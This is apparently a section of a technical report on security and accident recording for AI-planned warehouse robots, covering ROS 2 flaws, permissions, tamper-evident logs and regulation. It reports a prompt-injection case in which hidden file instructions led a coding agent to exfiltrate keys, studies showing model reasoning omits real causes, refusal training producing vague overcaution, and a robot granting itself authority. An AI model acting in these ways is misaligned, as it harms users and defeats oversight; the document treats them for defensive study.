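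The most thorough published test of this system dates from 2022. Deng, Xu and colleagues, in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, built a mathematical model of how ROS 2 handles messages and used software to search it for states that break the security rules. They assumed that an attacker already controls one robot in a fleet, and found four flaws:

- **Old permissions survive.** When the owner issued a new permission file, the old one kept its valid signature, so a hijacked robot could go on using it.
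- **Running programs keep their access.** ROS 2 loaded permissions only when a program started, so a program that never restarted never lost any.
- **The default settings leak information.** Messages were signed but not fully encrypted, which revealed which robots were communicating and on what topics.
- **The official examples are too generous.** Most permission files in the official sample projects contained more than each node needed, and developers copy these examples.

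The second flaw is relying on the result of an earlier permission check, which Saltzer and Schroeder had warned against 47 years before. In a simulated airport, a cleaning robot kept its old permissions as it moved from area to area, until it could close the automatic doors in all of them and block the other robots.

Deng and colleagues also tried the attacks on three small wheeled robots in a model warehouse. The hijacked robot reported false positions for a second robot, so the central planner sent the second robot the wrong way. That robot crashed into walls and other robots when its own obstacle avoidance was off, but stopped when it was on. The demonstration was small and they don't report how many times each outcome occurred, but it is direct evidence that a limit on the robot itself can make a security failure cause a delay instead of a collision.

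The fixes were incomplete at publication. The ROS 2 maintainers acknowledged the flaws and added instructions to the test version for cancelling old certificates by hand, but no automatic solution. Corrections for the leaky default settings existed but were not in the main version. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* still listed three of the flaws in February 2026, but it is a survey of earlier research and doesn't establish that current releases have them. Some reported flaws may not exist. Several third parties dispute another supposed weakness in ROS 2's access control, according to *CVE-2024-29450*, an entry by the security company Tenable.

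An operator can have an inspector withdraw one permission while a robot is running to check whether the program loses access. If it doesn't, the operator should restart the affected programs after every permission change and set permission files to expire soon, for example after a day, to limit how long an intruder can use them.

### The cost in delay

Every check takes time, which is the usual reason for leaving security off. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) tested DDS, the messaging standard that ROS 2 uses, in a medical system. Security increased the average delay for small messages because encryption and integrity checks add a fixed overhead to each message. Protecting messages in batches reduced that overhead, but batching adds a delay of its own. If a robot sends 100 messages a second in batches of ten, the first message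 in each batch waits 90 milliseconds, during which the warehouse robot travels up to 13.5 cm. That delay makes batching unsuitable for stop commands, though it is acceptable for data such as battery histories.

Whether a delay matters depends on the control loop. Deng and colleagues designed a stronger encryption scheme to fix the flaws they had found, and it added about 4 milliseconds to each message. The warehouse robot travels 6 mm in that time. But *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* reports that controlling a legged robot takes 100 to 1,000 messages a second. At 1,000 a second, the delay lasts four cycles, which a robot that balances on its legs may not tolerate. The scheme also raised processor use during navigation from 42.5% to 62.9%, whereas ROS 2's built-in security barely changed it.

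Laboratory averages may understate the problem. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (2026), a review, notes that tests on quiet networks can't reproduce the irregular delays that encryption causes when a robot is busy. An operator should therefore measure the longest delay on a fully loaded robot. The review also describes Zenoh, an alternative messaging system that applies security only at chosen boundaries, which limits the overhead to traffic that needs protection. For the warehouse robot, a sensible boundary is between the main computer and the motion controller. The fast loop between the motion controller and the wheels can run without encryption as long as nothing else shares that wire.

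### Zero trust in industrial equipment

Zero trust applies complete mediation to a whole organisation. Systems keep checking who is making a request and under what circumstances, even when it comes from inside the network. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026), written with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, is a guide to doing this around machinery. It is intended mainly for US government organisations, but any company with operational technology can use it.

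The agencies warn that applying office-style zero trust wholesale to OT is neither reasonable nor feasible. An office computer can lock out a user and apologise later, while a machine may be in the middle of a movement. Several of their recommendations would suit the warehouse robot:

- Permissions should cover individual data points. Manufacturer support might read the motor temperature but not write the stopping distance, even if one controller holds both.
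- Remote users should enter only through a computer like the broker in the gateway zone, and should have to give a second proof of identity.
- Office and OT login systems should be separate, so that a stolen email password doesn't open the way to the machines.
- Suppliers should have access only during agreed maintenance windows.

Limiting support access to maintenance windows can greatly reduce the time an account is open. A permanent support account is open for 8,760 hours a year. If support needs twelve two-hour sessions a year, temporary access is open for 24 hours, or 1/365 of the time. A thief with the password can still wait for a session or talk someone into opening one, so the risk will fall by a smaller proportion than the hours.

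CISA and its partners also rank signing above encryption for most OT traffic. Signing proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. If a certificate expires, the receiver can still read a signed message, whereas an expired certificate on an encrypted link may halt the machine. However, signed but unencrypted messages reveal who is communicating with whom, which is the leak that Deng and colleagues found. Inside the warehouse, that leak is usually acceptable if it keeps the robot working. The agencies do call for encryption on links that enter or leave the control network, such as the planner's.

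The guide is expert advice and not the result of trials, so it can't show how many break-ins its measures would prevent.

### Open-ended tasks

Permission lists suit a machine with a fixed job, but people give AI systems tasks that nobody listed in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues use the example of an agent told to comment on one item in a project tracker. The agent needs only to open that item and write in the comment box. Until the request arrives, nobody can write a policy limited to those two actions, and the next request may need a different policy. Giving the agent broad access avoids this problem but abandons least privilege.

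In the report on AI agents that accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues recommend tying permissions to the current task instead of to the agent, adjusting them as the task changes, and requiring explicit authorisation for anything wider. They call least privilege one of the clearest areas of agreement among governments and developers, though not yet an enforceable rule. Their report is about general-purpose AI agents, not robots in particular.

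Permission for a task has to come from outside the model that requests it. Otherwise, an intruder who controlled the warehouse robot's planner could get a new three-minute permit by proposing a new task. The checker therefore looks for a matching order in a system that the planner can't write to.

Suppose a supervisor tells the robot to "tidy up aisle 7". No order matches, so a person has to approve the plan. This works only if such requests are rare. If 40 robots each do 200 tasks in a 16-hour day, and 1% need approval, someone gets a request every 12 minutes. At 10%, it is one every 72 seconds, and the person will soon approve them without reading them. To keep requests rare, the operator can define common chores in advance as standard tasks with their own limits.

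Least privilege is harder to apply to a home robot that people ask to do almost anything. No list of tasks will be complete, and the owner won't want to approve each step. Fixed limits on speed, force and area still apply, but they can't determine whether a robot should leave a knife on the table.

Robots can learn new skills after their permissions are set, which raises a related problem. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) proposes letting a robot learn freely while a gate outside the model checks each action by its effect rather than its name. In the paper's example, it is harmless for a robot to learn to grip lower because a glass shelf flexes. If the robot turns this into a general rule to override grip limits when uncertain, it gives itself new authority, which the scheme would allow only with the operator's signature.

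Qin and colleagues also report that training a model to refuse certain actions tended to make it vaguely cautious instead of teaching it the operator's specific rule, which is a reason to keep the rule outside the model. They built the system they recommend, and they acknowledge that its guarantee depends on the gate judging effects correctly, which is still an unsolved problem for open-ended actions. Effects are much easier to judge for a robot when they can mostly be described by position, speed and load.

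### Permitted actions that add up to harm

A checker that examines requests one at a time can approve every step of a harmful plan. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case involving Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which could read files and could also run a common network test without asking the user. Hidden instructions in a file led it to read secret keys and then send them out inside the network test. The paper summarises eleven real attacks on AI agents and links all of them to a failure to control where information went, but only six to a failure of least privilege. The researchers chose the cases and none involved a robot, so the proportions mean little, but the cases suggest that tight permissions alone are not enough.

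Physical effects can add up too. Suppose the warehouse has a raised floor that can hold 800 kg, and the checker allows pallets of up to 120 kg on it. Seven 120 kg pallets would put 840 kg there, even though each delivery is permitted. Engineers can't list every bad combination in advance, since even 12 kinds of task make about 249,000 sequences of five. Checking the state that each action would produce is more practical. The checker keeps a running total of the weight on the floor and refuses the seventh pallet, whichever robot brings it. Similar rules can keep one route to each exit clear or limit how many robots enter an aisle.

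The checker then needs information from the whole fleet, so part of it has to run on a warehouse server. If the connection fails, each robot should fall back on its own stricter limits, such as a ban on deliveries to the raised floor. The checker will still allow some harmful combinations because nobody thought of a rule for them.

### Emergencies

Strict permissions can be dangerous when something has already gone wrong. Suppose the robot has pinned someone against a shelf. The safety controller blocks it from moving because the lidar detects a person. The technician with the handset has gone home, and the login server is down.

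CISA and its partners call emergency access "non-negotiable" and advise organisations to write the procedures beforehand. They suggest short-lived, strictly audited "break-glass" accounts. The warehouse could provide two kinds of emergency access.

The robot has a lever that releases its spring-loaded brakes so that people nearby can push it away to free a trapped person. Anyone can use the lever, without power or a password. The lever is suitable only on a level floor, because a 200 kg robot would roll on a ramp once its brakes were released.

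For everything else, the night shift supervisor has a sealed card that works without the login server. The card lets the supervisor drive one robot at up to 0.3 m/s for 15 minutes. It doesn't allow changes to software, safety limits or logs, because moving a robot out of the way doesn't require them. Breaking the seal alerts the site manager, who reviews the reason and the robot's movements the next working day and then issues a new card.

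Without the review, the card will become a routine way to skip the rules. If staff break the seal every week, the normal permissions are probably too tight and the operator should widen them. CISA and its partners similarly say that when temporary access for suppliers takes too long to approve, people set up unofficial ways around it. A technician who waits an hour at 3 a.m. for a support session may install an unapproved remote-access program, leaving the warehouse with an undocumented link as well as a permission problem.

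### Equipment that cannot authenticate

Most operational technology (OT) networks have no authentication or encryption, according to CISA and its partners. The warehouse's packing stations may have a twenty-year-old conveyor that starts whenever it receives the right electrical message from any sender, including one that a permission table bars from using it.

The agencies recommend adding the missing checks around such a machine. A small gateway in front of the conveyor could accept only signed commands from the warehouse systems and pass on only "start" and "stop". Anyone who connects a laptop between the gateway and the conveyor can still control the conveyor, so that stretch of cable should be short and inside a locked cabinet. If several workers have to share one account on an old console, the operator can keep the console in a locked room and change the password when one of them leaves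 the job.

Monitoring can reduce some of the remaining risks. The agencies suggest an alert when one device sends messages too often, which can reveal an impostor even if nobody can interpret the messages. Such an alert might have caught the simulated version of the attack by Deng and colleagues, in which the hijacked robot sent false positions more often than the real robot sent true ones. But an alert doesn't stop the first false command, so the conveyor also needs its own guard and stop button.

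The operator should eventually replace the conveyor with one that can check signatures. That may be years away, and the agencies note that buyers often leave the security features of newer equipment switched off so that it connects more easily to older machines.

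## What must be recorded so that an outsider can reconstruct events?

Suppose the warehouse robot hits a packer beside station 3 at 9:12 one morning. The lidar may have failed to detect her, the planner may have requested something unusual, or someone may have changed a safety setting overnight. An investigator who wasn't there needs records to determine which of these happened.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical care robot that fails to call for help when an elderly woman collapses. It argues that without a recorder, her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn why the robot failed, and the manufacturer might not be able to find out either.

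### The contents of the log

For the collision at station 3, the investigator would need these records:

| Record | Example | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronised time | Clock readings from the main computer, safety controller and gateway | The order of events |
| Sensor inputs or summaries | Nearest lidar distance, ten times a second | Whether the robot detected the packer |
| Versions | Planning model, software, aisle map and permission table | Which system to test |
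| Proposed commands | Planner asks to take a box to station 3 | What the AI requested |
| Refused commands | Checker rejects a route through a closed aisle | Whether there was trouble before the collision |
| Executed commands | Speed commanded and speed measured at the wheels | Whether the motors followed the command |
| Overrides | Packer presses the red button at 9:12:04 | Whether the stop button worked |
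| Access | An engineer logs in at the robot from 2:10 to 2:20 | Who could have changed something |
| Configuration changes | Stopping distance goes from 1 m to 0.3 m at 2:14 | Whether the safety settings were correct |

Small clock errors can reverse the apparent order of events. If the main computer's clock is 0.4 seconds ahead of the safety controller's, its log entries will appear 0.4 seconds too late relative to the controller's, and the robot travels 60 cm in that time at top speed. An investigator might then conclude that the robot detected the packer too late when it actually braked too late. The computers should synchronise their clocks regularly and log any remaining difference.

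The investigator also has to match log entries to the task they belong to. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a finance company whose AI agents checked the identities of credit applicants. The company logged the agents' use of software tools, but nobody could match those entries to particular applicants' cases. An out-of-date policy among the agents' documents also led to unnecessary checks on customers. Internal audits and routine observation, not attack tests, exposed problems like these. This is one company's experience and did not involve robots, but a warehouse also has several programs working on one task. The order system should give each task a number that every program copies into its log entries, and each entry should identify the map and rules in use at the time.

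The log should also record people's actions. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors miss how people delegate work to an AI and whether they really oversee it. If the checker sends the dispatcher an alert and nothing happens, the dispatcher may have ignored it or never received it. The log should show when the alert appeared on the screen and what the dispatcher did next.

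### A separate identity for the AI

CISA's December 2025 guidance advises operators to log AI decisions under an identity distinct from those of users and machines. If the planner worked under the dispatcher's login, the log would show that the dispatcher had sent the robot to station 3. The dispatcher could get the blame for the planner's mistake, or could make a mistake and blame the planner. Logging the planner's decisions under the robot's identity wouldn't be enough either, because the motion controller and other programs also run on the robot.

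The entry needs to identify both the AI and whoever it acts for. Bengio and colleagues describe a proposal from the OpenID Foundation, an industry standards group, in which an agent proves its identity and who authorised it. An entry might read "planner, version 5.3, session 881, for dispatcher 12, task 48213". The session number matters because all 40 robots may use the same cloud model.

Reconstructing events is harder when one agent creates others. Bengio and colleagues note that some systems create and destroy agents so quickly that permanent identities are impractical. Each temporary agent can instead get an identity that expires when its task ends, and the log can record which agent created it.

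### Why a model's explanation isn't proof

A language model can give a reason for each plan, and Bengio and colleagues recommend logging its reasoning. The log can give an investigator ideas to test, but the model's explanation is another of its outputs and may not describe what caused the plan.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers, using exam-style questions with added hints. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, changed its answer to follow a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average. That figure doesn't carry over to current robot planners, but the result shows that a plausible explanation can omit the real cause.

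A better test is to change one input and run the model again. Suppose the planner chose an odd route to station 3 and its output listed congestion as the reason, but the camera image showed a box with strange text on it. The investigator runs the saved request 50 times with the original image and 50 times with the text blanked out. If the planner chooses the odd route 44 times with the text and 3 times without it, the text was probably the main cause, not congestion.

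To repeat a planner's decision, an investigator needs the exact images the planner received, its standing instructions, the model version and the settings that control randomness. The investigator also needs the model itself, so the contract should oblige the supplier to keep retired versions available for investigations.

### How a tamper-evident log works

Someone who reduced the stopping distance at 2:14 might want to edit the log afterwards. A tamper-evident log makes such a change detectable by linking each entry to the one before it:

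hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, and || joins them. H is a hash function, like the one inspectors use to fingerprint a robot's files. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry.

A toy hash function shows the effect. Multiply the previous hash by 31, add the new entry, and keep the last three digits. The starting value is 7, and the entries are stopping distances in centimetres. Someone changes the second entry from 30 to 100 to hide the reduction:

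| Entry | Original value | Original hash | Value after the edit | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 317 | 100 | 317 |
| 2 | 30 | 857 | 100 | 927 |
| 3 | 100 | 667 | 100 | 837 |

An outsider who recalculates the hashes gets 927 for the second entry, but the log contains 857. This mismatch shows the outsider where to look. Correcting the second hash only moves the mismatch to the third entry.

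With the toy function, it is easy to find two inputs with the same hash. For example, a second entry of 1,030 would also give 857. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

### What the chain cannot do

A hash chain shows that a log entry hasn't changed since it was written, but not that the entry was true. If a mirror causes a false lidar reading, the chain will preserve the false distance. The first entry could also be false, and there is no earlier history to check it against. An independent inspector should therefore witness the start of the log and compare the recorded versions and settings with those on the robot.

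The chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If the recorder writes an entry every second to confirm that it is working, a gap will show that it was switched off, but a program that leaves out one kind of event leaves no gap. To find such omissions, the investigator needs a second source, such as the gateway's traffic records or the model supplier's own list of requests.

Finally, whoever controls the whole log can change an entry, recalculate every later hash and present a chain with no breaks. The usual defence is to lodge the latest hash with an outsider, such as an insurer, every hour. The owner can then rewrite only the entries made since the last lodging. An SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so for 40 robots this takes

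32 × 24 × 40 ≈ 31 kilobytes a day.

The insurer learns nothing about the warehouse from a hash if each log entry includes a random number that prevents guessing. But the insurer can't use the hash to restore a log that the owner deletes, so preserving the evidence requires a copy stored elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues describe a framework from IBM as making logs "tamper-proof", but a hash chain only makes tampering detectable.

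### How much data a robot produces

If the warehouse robot writes 1,000 records a second of 200 bytes each, a day's log takes

1,000 × 200 × 86,400 ≈ 17 GB.

Video needs much more. Two cameras at 5 megabits a second each produce

2 × 5,000,000 / 8 × 86,400 = 108 GB a day.

Forty robots produce about 5 terabytes of data a day, so operators usually keep video only around trigger events, such as hard braking, a collision or someone pressing a stop button. Each robot continuously overwrites a short buffer, and a trigger saves its contents. Saving the 30 seconds before and after each event takes 75 MB, so 20 events a day need only 1.5 GB.

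### What triggers miss

Event-triggered recording works only if the robot detects the event. If the lidar misses someone who jumps out of the way, the robot neither brakes nor saves video. That near miss may be the best warning the operator will get before a collision. A pallet in front of the fire exit wouldn't trigger a recording either.

The cause may also come long before the event. In the collision at station 3, someone changed the stopping distance seven hours earlier, so 30 seconds of video would show the packer but not the person who made the change. An intruder could also overwrite an older recording by setting off enough false triggers to fill the storage.

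Short random recordings will usually miss a single event. If the robot saves a random 10-second clip every ten minutes, the chance of catching any part of a 5-second near miss is about 15/600, or 2.5%. Random clips can still reveal repeated behavior, such as the robot regularly passing too close to people.

A longer video buffer is better because it gives staff more time to report a near miss and save the recording. A one-terabyte drive on the robot holds about nine days of video from both cameras. The operator should keep the small text log continuously and lock saved recordings against overwriting. Privacy is a stronger objection than cost, because storage is cheap but the robot would hold nine days of images of everyone who works there.

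### From flight recorders to robots

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It argues that investigators would need the recorder to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public is unlikely to trust robots without it.

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea of a data recorder for robots into a draft standard. The format has fields for sensor readings, the position commanded for each motor and the position it reached, and a code and reason for each decision. The recorder stores the time from both its own clock and the robot's, in case they differ. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot's work. The recorder must also store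 the name and contact details of a responsible person.

As a first draft, it leaves large gaps. Almost all the fields for the robot's activity are optional, so a recorder could comply while storing little more than the time. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest records. Each record has a checksum that reveals accidental damage, but the checksum is not cryptographic, so someone who edits a record can calculate a new one. For the warehouse robot, the operator should make the decision and motor fields compulsory and add a hash chain.

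Road vehicles have had recorders for longer. These event data recorders save measurements such as speed and braking from just before a crash. The engineering association IEEE published a standard for them in 2004 and revised it in 2021. US rules long required five seconds of data at two readings a second. A rule adopted in December 2024 extends this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, but the recorder still misses anything that went wrong earlier in the journey.

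Speed and braking data don't show whether a person or the software was driving. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that can keep their lane without the driver's attention, therefore requires a second kind of recorder. It logs when the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre. These logs would help establish who was in control, but not why the software misinterpreted the road. Sensor data would help more with that question, and California requires driverless cars to save it from at least the 30 seconds before a collision.

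### Recording duties in EU law

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system" (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must make the system's operation traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*).

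However, Article 12 won't apply directly to the warehouse robot, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act that imposes these duties. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028.

The Machinery Regulation already has recording rules of its own. According to the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, a machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, legitimate or not. The retention periods depend on the record:

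| Record | Minimum retention |
|---|---|
| Logs of high-risk AI systems (AI Act) | Six months |
| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale (Machinery Regulation) | Five years after the upload |
| Safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems, in machines with self-evolving behaviour (Machinery Regulation) | One year after collection |

The Machinery Regulation's rules would probably cover the change to the stopping distance. They may not cover the planner's decision to leave a pallet in front of a fire exit, because the planner isn't a safety system.

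The two retention rules in the Machinery Regulation require data to be kept "exclusively" to show a national authority, on reasoned request, that the machine meets its requirements. They give an injured packer no right to see the data.

Bengio and colleagues see regulators converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct decisions. That describes where regulation is heading better than what it now requires. Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention tamper evidence, and the Machinery Regulation requires protection against corruption only for software and data that are critical to compliance. An operator who wants tamper-evident logs, such as hash-chained ones, would therefore need to require them in the contract.

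### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) while pulling over. Its cameras recorded this, so the dispute was about what Cruise told the authorities.

California's DMV said in its suspension order that the video Cruise showed it the next day ended when the car first stopped. The department learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video but a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the end. The staff did not describe the dragging aloud.

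Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and said the evidence didn't establish that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. Cruise had chosen and paid the firm, which is a reason for caution about that conclusion, though the report was quite critical of the company.

Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to a $1.5 million penalty in a consent order. That November, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement with the US Justice Department.

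The DMV watched a video over a bad connection, a problem that a better recorder would not have prevented. It would have been better off receiving the original file automatically, with a hash to confirm that the file was complete.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone and had his foot on the accelerator.

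Within minutes of the crash, the car sent a package of video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. When the plaintiffs asked for the data, Tesla said it couldn't find any such package. The plaintiffs' forensic expert then found traces of the upload on the car's Autopilot computer, and Tesla located the file on its servers. Tesla's lawyers told the court that the company had handled the data clumsily but hadn't hidden it.

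On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The jury ruled on the car's design and Tesla's warnings, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the company concealed evidence. Tesla said after the trial that it would appeal, and in February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict.

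The plaintiffs got the data because they could pay for an expert and because traces of the upload had survived on a chip. A packer with a minor injury probably couldn't do the same. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, but the Machinery Regulation requires records of some safety decisions to be kept for only one year. After an injury, the operator and the manufacturer should stop all routine deletion of related records until any claim is over.

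### Privacy, secrecy and access

A manager could also use the log to monitor staff. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues explain that safety-critical industries usually keep safety investigations separate from discipline, so that staff report mistakes openly. In aviation, information collected in a major accident investigation may not be used in legal claims.

Keeping all of a robot's records confidential would protect the manufacturer too much. There is a good case for keeping interviews and near-miss reports confidential, because they depend on people's willingness to speak. That reason doesn't apply to sensor logs, since a lidar records distances whether or not anyone might sue. The operator can promise not to use the logs to monitor staff and still give an injured person the machine's records of the accident.

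The injured person doesn't need to see other workers' faces, so an expert might get the video from ten minutes around the collision with those faces masked. Masking changes the file and therefore its hash, so an independent inspector has to check the original and confirm that the copy is otherwise the same. For each video, the chain should contain only the hash, so that the operator can delete old footage on schedule without breaking the chain.

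If manufacturers object that logs reveal trade secrets, such as the planner's standing instructions, the injured person's expert can read those under a confidentiality agreement, as experts do in other lawsuits. Security is a more serious concern. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs are a target because they can contain sensitive inputs. The warehouse's logs would show an intruder the aisle map, the safety settings and when each robot was unattended. Programs should never write passwords to the log, and the log server should record everyone who reads it.

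The operator could also give an encrypted copy of the relevant records to an independent custodian immediately after any collision. The contract would specify who can obtain the key, such as a safety regulator, a court or the injured person's expert, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer could decide alone what the others see. The custodian would also become a target for attackers, but it would hold only collision records and couldn't read them without the key.

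## Which laws and contracts can require these measures?

An operator can keep a connection register or name an owner for each sensor without anyone's permission, but it can't inspect the manufacturer's cloud service or get notice of a new planning model unless the manufacturer cooperates. Manufacturers have the most reason to cooperate when a law or contract obliges them to.

Some laws bind the manufacturer, mostly before it sells the product, while others bind the company that runs the equipment, for as long as it does so. In the table, "required" means a rule imposes a concrete duty of that kind, and "partly" means the duty is narrower or vaguer than the full measure.

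| Rule | Outside inspection | Connection register | Named owners | Least privilege | Records | Who checks, and when | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly | Outside body for a few listed categories, otherwise usually the manufacturer; before sale | January 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly | Usually the manufacturer; before sale | December 2027 |
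| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Partly | Absent | Partly | Partly | Partly | Manufacturer or outside body; before sale | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for products |
| UN Regulation No. 155, road vehicles | Partly | Partly | Absent | Partly | Partly | Approval authority; certificate lasts up to three years | July 2022 for new types in the EU, July 2024 for all new vehicles |
| US medical device law | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent | Food and Drug Administration; before sale | March 2023 |
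| US rule for ports and ships | Partly | Required | Partly | Required | Partly | Auditor, every year; Coast Guard approves the plan | July 2025 to July 2027, in stages |
| US pipeline directives | Partly | Required | Partly | Required | Partly | Operator, about a third of its measures each year; government can inspect | 2021, revised since |
| US power grid standards | Required | Required | Partly | Required | Partly | Regional oversight body, every three years for the most critical companies | 2008 |
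| US restriction on foreign-produced robots | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Federal Communications Commission; before a new model goes on sale | July 2026 |

None of these rules requires an owner for each sensor and override control. The nearest equivalent is a named officer for a whole site or company. The rules for ports, pipelines and power companies come closest to the five requirements, but they don't cover an ordinary warehouse.

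### EU rules for machines

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies to robots and other machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027. Those lawfully on the market before then can remain there, so the older directive still covers the warehouse's 40 robots, which have been in use since March 2026.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside body to assess six categories of product. Four are conventional, such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components and systems built into machines, if they use machine learning to ensure a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The Regulation's list of definitions doesn't explain "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a person-detection model that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes.

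The warehouse robot would probably avoid this assessment. Its safety controller follows fixed rules, and its language model plans work but performs no safety function. Safety controllers and sensors that detect people are on a second list of products, which manufacturers can assess themselves if they follow recognised European standards. These rules give manufacturers a good incentive to keep machine learning out of safety functions, in line with the December 2025 advice from CISA and its partners. But they also mean that no outside body has to check whether the planner leaves pallets in front of fire exits. When a machine contains a safety system that uses machine learning, the compulsory assessment covers only that system, so the outside body may never look at the phone app or the support link.

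The Regulation's general requirements are broader, and apply whoever does the assessment:

- Connecting another device to the machine must not create a hazard.
- The controls must withstand, where appropriate, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazardous situation.
- A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
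- Users must be able to test the safety functions where applicable, and the manufacturer must supply any special equipment and, where appropriate, the test procedures.

Manufacturers will find it hard to call an attack unforeseeable after someone has published it, as researchers did with the Bluetooth takeover of Unitree robots. The testing requirement is the most useful one for an independent inspector because it gives the operator a legal argument for obtaining the manufacturer's test equipment.

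The rules for learning machines are harder to predict, because the European Commission has to write equivalents of the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the list of requirements to carry over, which includes risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity, quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The new rules should apply by 2 August 2028, but either the European Parliament or the Council can block them.

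EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that a manufacturer should not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, which saves duplicate paperwork. However, the list leaves out the Act's duties for organisations that use high-risk AI, including the duty to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. A warehouse operator may therefore never have that duty for its robots, and assigning such people would be voluntary.

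### The manufacturer's cloud

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act deals more directly with the weaknesses that outsiders have found in robots. It covers products with digital elements, including the manufacturer's own cloud service if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. A server that shows one customer another's cameras, as DJI's did, would be a fault in the product. The planner could fall outside the Act if an independent company designed and runs it.

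Manufacturers must ship products with secure default settings, keep a software bill of materials and supply security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

Manufacturers can assess most products themselves and don't have to give buyers the software list, so the operator still needs a contract to get the list and to have an outsider test the cloud service.

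Since March 2023, US law has required manufacturers of connected medical devices to give the Food and Drug Administration a list of each device's software and a plan for handling security flaws before selling it. The agency can refuse an application that lacks them, but the law sets no schedule for outside security audits once the device is on sale.

### Road vehicles

UN Regulation No. 155 requires car, van, truck and bus manufacturers to show an approval authority how they manage cybersecurity from design to use on the road. The resulting certificate lasts up to three years. Manufacturers must include the vehicle's links with outside systems in their risk assessment, be able to analyse attempted attacks, and report the results of their monitoring at least once a year.

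The authority mainly checks whether the manufacturer identifies and manages its risks. A bus can pass even if its manufacturer could switch it off remotely, because the regulation requires manufacturers to manage remote access, not remove it. An approval certificate therefore would not have shown Oslo's transport operator what it learned from its own test.

In the United States, manufacturers instead certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which have no equivalent rule on cybersecurity. China's mandatory standard for vehicle cybersecurity, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

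### Ports, pipelines and the power grid

The US Coast Guard's rule for ports and ships is the most useful model for a warehouse. *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (Federal Register, 2025) sets minimum requirements to help detect, respond to and recover from cybersecurity risks. It covers US-flagged vessels, regulated port facilities and offshore installations, so it could apply to an automated vehicle in a container terminal but not to the same vehicle in an inland warehouse.

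Each owner or operator must name a cybersecurity officer. According to Professional Mariner's *Final rule details Coast Guard cybersecurity requirements*, the officer must keep the cybersecurity plan current, arrange inspections and an annual audit, and report incidents. The Maritime Executive's *Understanding the Coast Guard's Cybersecurity Rule* lists further duties, including network maps, approved lists of hardware and software, multi-factor authentication and cancelling old credentials.

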